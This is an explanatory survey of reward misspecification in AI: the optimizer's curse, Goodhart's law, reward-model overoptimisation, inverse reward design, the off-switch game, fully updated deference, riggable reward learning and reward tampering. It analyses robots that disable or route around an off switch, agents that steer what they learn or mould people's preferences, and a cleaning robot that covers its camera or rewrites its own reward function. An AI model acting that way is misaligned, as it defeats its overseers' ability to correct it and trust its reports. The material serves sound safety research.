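The first proof does not apply to posterior means, even though the agent still picks the highest of many estimates, because it requires estimates that average to the true value for each option. An option worth 2 gets an estimate of 2 on average, but a posterior mean of only 1. The posterior mean is instead correct on average over all the true values that might lie behind a given estimate. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of proper conditioning, because the agent knows the estimates and not the true values when it chooses.

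Discounting the estimates for noise changes the forecast, but it can change the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* generated nine boxes of 45 coins each, labelled with the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. A tenth box held 50 coins and had an accurate label. The highest of the nine noisy labels was 60, so someone who took the labels at face value would have chosen that box and got five fewer coins than the tenth box held.

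The proof of zero disappointment fails if the agent has the wrong prior or the wrong model of its errors. The outer average uses the true frequencies, while the agent calculates $m_k$ with its own probabilities, so $E[v_k \mid u]$ need not equal $m_k$. Suppose the agent in the example believes that its errors have variance 0.25 instead of 1. It multiplies its estimates by 0.8, forecasts 2.84 and still receives 1.77. If it overestimated the variance, it would receive more than it forecast. An agent with a very wide prior hardly discounts its estimates. Every such agent expects no disappointment by its own probabilities, so the fault shows only when someone compares forecasts with results.

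With many similar options, the agent can learn part of its prior from the estimates. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, in which the typical value of an option is itself uncertain. But estimates with a variance of 2 could come from true values with a variance of 1 or 1.75, so somebody has to measure the noise separately. One way is to collect a second, independent estimate of each option, then use the first set to choose and the second to forecast. In the example, the second estimate of the chosen option averages 1.77. Machine-learning developers do this when they select a model on one set of data and test it on another. The method removes the bias only if nobody uses the test set to choose.

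The curse also affects agents that learn from their own forecasts. In *Q-learning*, a common reinforcement learning method, the agent updates its estimate for an action using the highest of its current estimates for the next action, so it tends to learn values that are too high. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to value it. Companies face a similar problem when they launch the product changes that did best in trials. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the estimated effects of these changes are often too high.

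In all these cases, the shortfall is a belief error because the agent misestimates the value of its own objective. The arithmetic is the same if $u$ is the proxy and $v$ the intended value, as when a reward model scores answers with some noise. The agent may then know its proxy score exactly and receive the 3.55 it expected, but the intended value falls short of that score by 1.77, which is a proxy error that affects only the designer.

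### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency*, the rat example from *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), and the two examples about answer length from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

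| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It is only imperfectly correlated with the goal | A basketball team that drafts players by height alone misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down at extreme values | Longer answers are better among ordinary answers, but not beyond a certain length |
| Causal | It accompanies the goal without causing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
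| Adversarial | Somebody games it | Rat catchers in colonial Hanoi, paid by the tail, cut off tails and released the rats to breed |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* calls the easiest to beat because Bayesian discounting corrects for it. When errors are normally distributed, the curse never makes stronger selection harmful, because the expected true value is a fixed share of the estimate and so rises with it, though more slowly. If true value falls as the proxy rises, there must be another cause.

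### Heavy-tailed error

The fixed share depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. When a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous. A very high proxy score then probably comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error.

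The next table shows the average true value for a given estimate when true values are normally distributed with variance 1. Both kinds of error have variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Estimate | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the options with the most extreme scores are hardly better than average. An agent that modelled the error correctly would choose an option that scored 10 over one that scored 40. An agent that took the scores at face value, or discounted them all by the same proportion, would choose the option that scored 40.

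Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether the usual safeguard in RLHF prevents this. Developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from, hoping to keep the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence.

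Suppose that one answer in 100 million scores 10,000 because of an error in the reward model. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10. The divergence is about

$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001} - 0.001 \approx 0.01,$$

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If one answer in a trillion scores a million, giving it one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same 10 for a divergence of about 0.00015. The designer gains nothing in either case, since nearly all the answers are unchanged. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation leaves the intended value no better than it was at the start, which is milder than catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define it.

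If the true values and the errors are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with variance 1, and the proxy has a normal error of variance 4 for options whose true value is between -1 and 1, but no error for the rest. The error averages zero at every true value, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from options between -1 and 1, and the average true value behind those scores tends to 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong law, where it does harm.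 *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model scored too highly. The best example they found was so improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would make a policy diverge by 13.35 nats, for a gain of only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed a rare large error. The theorem proves only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

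### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of how true value changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

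They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, as in the example of the hundred options. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting gold score is 0, the fitted curves for the gold score are

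$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

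For best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 samples and return to its starting value at about 200 billion. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also diverged much more than best-of-n for the same improvement or deterioration, so divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

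Larger proxy models and more data improved the gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

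"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between proxy and gold scores in the early, rising part of the curve to regressional error. It attributes the later decline mostly to extremal error, as answers move away from those in the reward model's training data, and compares this to the harm from omitted attributes. Kwa and colleagues find the decline puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors should not produce one. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make answers worse.

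The gold model stood in for people, so the experiments could not detect errors in human judgement. The gold and proxy models may also have shared mistakes because both used the GPT-3 architecture.

### Later tests and revisions

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve again fitted well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. It had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

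Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

If answers have independent, normally distributed true values, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 3.6, which limits the gain to 2.69 standard deviations. An agent with perfect information would gain 2.51 on average. The amount of data also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. The permitted divergence should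 therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows faster, the developer risks overoptimising the proxy.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm of $M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and it did slightly better than the rule with noisy labels, so these data hardly distinguish the two. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. Returns diminish sharply in either case, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40 per cent. The experiments measured the peak by consulting the gold model, which developers working with human preferences cannot do. The experiments also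 did not include reinforcement learning.

### What each remedy repairs

The table compares the common remedies using the hundred options. In the last two rows, the agent averages the scores of four reward models, each with an error variance of 1. In the last row, half of each model's error variance comes from mistakes that all four models share.

| Method | Average forecast | Average true value | Disappointment |
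|---|---|---|---|
| highest of 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| highest of 100, estimate halved | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| highest of 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| highest of 100, four models, separate errors | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| highest of 100, four models, half the variance shared | 3.20 | 1.97 | 1.23 |

Discounting the estimates for their likely error corrects the forecast of how well the chosen option will do. It also improves the choice itself if some estimates are noisier than others. But it requires a correct model of the errors, which is hardest to obtain for the rare, extreme errors that matter most under strong selection.

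Limiting the search reduces disappointment here but also gives up true value, because more search is always better when errors are normal. A limit helps when more search would push the true value past its peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The form of the limit matters too. Best-of-n sampling can make any given answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. With 100 samples, the one-in-100-million answer that scored 10,000 would appear at most once in a million, whereas a policy with a divergence of only 0.01 could give it once in a thousand.

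Of these remedies, only using several reward models improves the information behind the choice. Averaging their scores cancels their separate errors, and taking the lowest score protects against an answer that only one model overrates. Neither helps with errors that all the models share, such as those from training on the same mistaken labels. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or pessimistic scoring reduced the damage from overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

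## Treating the stated objective as evidence of the intended one

A designer who averages several reward models, or discounts their scores for noise, still gives the system a stated measure to maximise. Stuart Russell thinks designers should not treat any stated measure as the final objective. He wants machines that start out unsure what people want and use what people say, write and do as evidence about it.

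### Russell's standard model and its replacement

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a *standard model* of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. On this view, a machine is intelligent if its actions "can be expected to achieve" its objectives. Russell thinks this definition is reasonable for people, who have objectives of their own, but calls it a mistake for machines, because people can rarely specify what they want completely and correctly.

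The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a self-driving car. Every journey carries some risk of injury, so a car with safety as its only goal would stay in the garage. The designers would have to decide in advance how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. In a laboratory they could reset the system, correct the objective and try again, but on the road a mistake may hurt someone before they notice it. Russell and Norvig concede that almost all the technical material in their book still assumes the standard model, in which the machine is given a fully specified objective.

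Russell's replacement is a machine whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. The machine doesn't know what these are, but it can learn about them from people's choices, commands, requests and even inaction. The phrase "can be expected" leaves open who does the expecting. In the formal versions it is the machine, which chooses a policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$\text{standard model: } \max_\pi E_{\text{robot}}[\,\hat r(o) \mid \pi\,] \qquad \text{replacement: } \max_\pi E_{\text{robot}}[\,r^*(o) \mid \pi\,].$$

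In the second formula, the robot averages over possible intended objectives as well as possible states of the world. It still maximises the expectation of a fixed objective, but that objective is now the unknown $r^*$ instead of the stated $\hat r$.

The change makes no difference if the machine can learn nothing more about $r^*$, because it can then average the possible objectives into one and maximise that, as in the standard model. Russell accepts this, but points out that averaging is invalid if more evidence could arrive, because the machine may do better by waiting or asking for it. In Marklund and colleagues' simplified model, asking at the right moment reduced the information a designer had to supply from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. RLHF gets only part of this benefit if developers freeze the reward model, because the language model then maximises it like any other fixed proxy.

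### Inverse reward design

A designer's reward function is evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which her reward function leaves out. A robot that took the function literally might drive through it. But a function that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on every map Alice considered, so the robot can't infer from the omission that she doesn't mind lava.

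Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde M$ be that environment and $\xi$ the path the robot would take there if it maximised $\hat r$. The probability that a designer with objective $r^*$ writes $\hat r$ is

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, E[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \hat r, \tilde M\,]\big).$$

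The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. If it is zero, she chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's probabilities for the intended objective:

$$P(r^* \mid \hat r, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, E[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \hat r, \tilde M\,]\big)}{Z(r^*)}\; P(r^*).$$

Here $P(r^*)$ is the prior, and $Z(r^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without $Z$, the robot would favour objectives that give a high score to every path.

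Suppose Alice can write only two proxies, one that favours dirt and one that favours grass. On her map, each leads to a path worth 2 to someone with the matching preference and 0 to someone with the opposite one. If $\beta$ is 1 and she prefers dirt, she writes the dirt proxy with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. A robot that began undecided and received the dirt proxy would be about 88 per cent sure that she prefers dirt. It would remain as uncertain about lava as before, since her map has none.

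Calculating $Z$ exactly would require planning a path for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot computes how it would behave on the training map under the stated reward, then learns from that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it made up 5 per cent of the terrain. In the simpler experiments the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones it received only 50 numerical features for each square, and the designer had not built a lava detector. Robots that inferred the objective and planned cautiously entered lava in fewer runs than robots that maximised the stated reward. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training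 but disagreed about lava, with one classifying it as the target. All methods did worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot began to plan.

These tests used simulated designers and simple rewards, each a weighted sum of features. The method can't find the intended objective if the prior assigns no probability to anything close to it. For example, if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express Alice's preferences.

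### Why the robot plans cautiously

After the robot infers a range of possible objectives, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of them and choose the path with the best worst-case value across the sample. They reject maximising the average because that ignores the robot's uncertainty. If crossing lava is equally likely to be worth anything from -10 to 10, the average is 0, and the robot would take the shortcut just as the literal robot does. The worst objective in the sample values the lava at nearly -10.

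This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), collects a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one set of probabilities. It plans with the average objective but notes that cautious planning is another option. Using the average is reasonable if the training environments cover most of what the robot will encounter, but it does not protect against lava if none of those environments contained any.

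Worst-case planning also depends on what is scored as zero, which doesn't matter when the robot maximises an average. If the cleaning robot scores water as zero, solvent is worth +3 on a sealed floor and -27 on an unsealed one. Solvent's worst result is lower than water's, so the cautious robot uses water. If the robot scores solvent as zero, water is worth -3 on a sealed floor and +27 on an unsealed one. Water now has the lower worst result, so the same rule chooses solvent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point to score as zero. Of three they tried, average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary between settings, so the designer has to get this decision right too.

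### Assistance games and the off switch

A robot that isn't sure of its objective could also ask what it is. An *assistance game*, originally called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), models a person and a robot who receive the same payoff, although only the person knows the reward function. The robot has a prior over reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act. Because the person knows that the robot is learning, they may choose actions to teach it.

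*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple game of this kind. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Only the person knows $U$.

If the person always chooses correctly, waiting produces $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ is, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

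$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the larger of the expected values of acting and of switching off, all under the robot's probabilities. If the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, however confident the robot is that the action is good. The advantage is the smaller of the expected loss that a refusal prevents and the expected gain that an approval allows.

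The result depends on the person's decision being related to $U$. If approval were random, with probability $p$ regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth $pE[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. The robot lets the person switch it off because the person's choice carries information about what they want.

The cleaning robot is uncertain about the floor, not the owner's wishes, but the same argument applies because it uses only the robot's probabilities for $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of the person's objective may still lack a fact that the person knows. If using water has a value of zero and the robot assigns a 0.95 probability to the floor being sealed, the expected value of using solvent is 0.95 × 3 - 0.05 × 27 = 1.5. Asking someone who can always tell whether the floor is sealed raises the expected value to 0.95 × 3 =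 2.85. The next table adds a judge who gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time on both kinds of floor.

| Choice | Expected by the robot | Average with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Use solvent without asking | 1.5 | -9 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 2.85 | 1.8 |
| Ask a judge who errs 40 per cent of the time | 1.17 | -3.24 |
| Use water | 0 | 0 |

With a perfect judge, the robot asks, and the owner gains 1.8 per floor over water, the same as with a perfect seal sensor. With the poor judge, the robot expects less from asking than from acting, so it uses solvent and loses 9 points per floor. Asking would have been better, but still worse than using water every time. The robot asks whenever it thinks the judge errs less than about 32 per cent of the time, but with the true probabilities, asking is better than water only if the judge errs less than about 14 per cent of the time. A robot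 with the right objective but a false belief about floors can therefore ask when it should use water, or use solvent when even asking would be better.

The outcome also depends on how the judge's errors vary with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, with the probability of approval rising smoothly with $U$. If such a judge refuses good solvent jobs 40 per cent of the time, the same formula implies that they approve harmful ones only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The robot's expected value from asking is then about 1.68, so it asks, and the true average is 0.81 above water. The person's ability to stop a large loss affects this result much more than their reliability on small matters.

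If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person approves, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

A correction occurs when the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on $U$. The second is the loss from being overruled by someone whose decisions are unrelated to $U$. A car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure of its task, and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

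In simulations where the robot saw a noisy signal of the customer's preference, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian figure. A designer could give the robot a stronger incentive to defer by making it less certain, but the extra uncertainty reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's model of people is wrong

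The inequality holds for whatever probabilities the robot has, including badly mistaken ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a case where one robot in ten has a sign error in its program. One action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, and an alternative is worth 1. $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the person knows which. A faulty robot uses the formula $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It calculates that the first action is better than the alternative whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice.

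If $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50 points from the faulty robot's action. This happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other 95 per cent of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the robot has a negative expected value for the person whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the designer instead hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the switch, it does, and the expected value is negative again.

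Carey also considers paying the robot to shut down. A large payment makes the working robots shut down too, so the person gains nothing. A payment that exactly matches what the robot would have earned works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, and fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. His examples are consistent with the off-switch theorem, but they show how much of the robot's program has to be correct for the theorem to apply.

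The formal conditions for obedience are also demanding. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together ensure that a CIRL agent shuts down when asked. They include the agent being able to control its own shutdown, the agent knowing what the person observes, and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown. A nervous owner who sometimes stops a robot for no reason violates the last condition.

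More recent theory also supports separating shutdown from the task. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five of the paper's criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments the agent can switch itself off, take an action that can be catastrophic, or permanently replace its later rewards with a larger constant. The paper instead proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out some actions before the agent considers its task. This is a mathematical result, not a test of a working system. A designer would also have to define the safety rewards, which brings back some of the difficulty of specifying objectives that Russell wanted to avoid.

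*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who makes mistakes. If the robot has the right model, inferring the person's preferences and acting on them gives at least as much value on average as always obeying. In the paper's simulations, however, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still learned to do better than the person's orders. A designer who isn't sure whether something matters to people should therefore include it in the robot's model.

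Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot estimates preferences by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. With the right features, this method should agree with nearly any sensible first order. The robot therefore obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the experiment, and calculates what fraction of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the fraction is low, the robot probably lacks some relevant features, so it keeps obeying. The check improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others. Carey gives the counterexample of a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time.

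Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires a model of human error. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose. He lists modelling human error as an open problem, along with how a machine should balance different people's conflicting preferences.

### Fully updated deference

Under the off-switch argument, a robot has a reason to defer only while the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the *problem of fully updated deference*, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents as a reply to Russell's research group at Berkeley. A robot that wants to learn its objective can observe people instead of obeying them. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to let them correct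 it.

Suppose the cleaning robot's judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of floor, and the robot knows this. At first the robot expects 2.64 from asking and 1.5 from acting, so it asks. If further observation makes it 99.9 per cent sure that the floor is sealed, it expects 2.85 from asking and 2.97 from acting, so it uses solvent without asking. A refusal at this point would lower its confidence only to about 98 per cent, which is still above the 90 per cent that makes solvent worthwhile, and the robot would attribute the refusal to a mistake by the judge.

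Defenders of uncertain objectives can reply that a well-informed robot should behave this way. If its 99.9 per cent figure is accurate, the judge's refusals are usually wrong, and deferring to them would leave the owner worse off. In Milli and colleagues' model, too, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. On this view, anyone who wants the robot to defer forever wants it to ignore evidence.

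The reply works if the robot's confidence is justified, but an off switch matters most when it isn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour, and could learn it perfectly without ever considering that people might not want the paperclips. More evidence helps a robot choose among the objectives it considers possible, but can't lead it to one that its prior excludes.

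One response is to give the robot a prior broad enough to include the right objective. Carey objects that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will need approximations, which may contain their own errors. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An uncertain robot can therefore have a reason to defer at a particular moment, but that reason may not last.

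### Steering what the robot learns

A robot that is rewarded according to what it learns about its objective may also try to control what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". A child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the objective by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if doing so loses 1 point under either objective, because the remaining 9 points are still more than 1.

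Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the average of the objectives it expects to learn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, with the program rewarded if that side wins. If the program can swap the two objectives before the toss, each remains equally likely, so the swap does not rig the process. The program will still make the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

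In experiments with a small grid, an agent could walk to either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The standard agent took its objective from the first parent it asked, and gave each career equal weight if it asked nobody. The experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct. The *counterfactual* agent used the answer the mother would give if the agent followed a fixed default policy of going to her, regardless of what it actually did.

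| What the parents will say | Standard agent's policy | Its own estimate | Correct value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| both the same, either answer equally likely | ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

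In the first two rows, the standard agent knows in advance what each parent will say. In the first, it still makes a trip to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because hearing "doctor" would take away the value it assigns to the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. Its estimate of its own performance is higher than the counterfactual agent's, but its correct value is less than half as high. The standard agent does as well as the counterfactual one only in the last row, where the parents always agree and asking reveals a fact that the agent can't affect.

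The counterfactual method can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent will write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. However, designers must define the counterfactual precisely, and settle a great deal else, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, but Russell's proposal depends on people providing information during that time.

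The two positions are compatible if the robot treats what people do as evidence about an objective that is already fixed. The basic assistance game works this way, since the person's reward function is set before play begins. The robot may choose which questions to ask, but with a correct model it can't expect to gain by choosing questions that draw out a convenient answer, because the answer doesn't change what the person wants. The problem arises when a designer treats the answer itself as the objective, as the child does.

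Even a correctly designed robot would have this problem if people's wishes changed in response to what it did. Russell acknowledges that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and asks whether it should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. A machine that serves the 2022 preferences has nothing to gain by changing them, but it may have to keep pursuing wishes the person no longer has. If it serves the 2035 preferences, it can raise its score by influencing what the person will want by then.

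## Scoring predicted states or received reward

The performance measure in *Intelligent Agents* scores states of the environment, so an agent cannot succeed by deluding itself. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, because the agent receives a *reward signal*, a number that a program calculates from sensor readings, and may be able to change both the program and the sensors. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, designers want an AI to put an apricot on a plate and intend this to be its only way of obtaining reward. An AI that could alter the connection between the reward button and its input could obtain reward without moving the apricot.

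### One robot and three scores

Suppose the cleaning robot has ten minutes with a dirty floor. Its reward function gives 1 for each full minute in which its camera shows a clean floor. Cleaning takes four minutes. Taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens takes one minute. Rewriting the reward function to give 10 a minute, whatever the camera shows, takes two minutes.

Let $s_t$ be the state of the floor at time $t$, $o_t$ the camera's reading, $R_t$ the reward function in place at that time, and $R_0$ the one in place when the robot makes its plan. The robot could maximise either of these:

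$$\text{received reward: } E_{\text{robot}}\Big[\sum_t R_t(o_t)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{predicted states: } E_{\text{robot}}\Big[\sum_t R_0(s_t)\Big].$$

Both averages use the robot's probabilities. The second objective uses the present function instead of future ones, and scores states instead of readings. Another objective in the table uses the present function but still scores readings.

| Plan | Received reward | Present function, predicted readings | Present function, predicted states |
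|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cover the lens | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Rewrite the function | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens, then clean | 9 | 9 | 5 |

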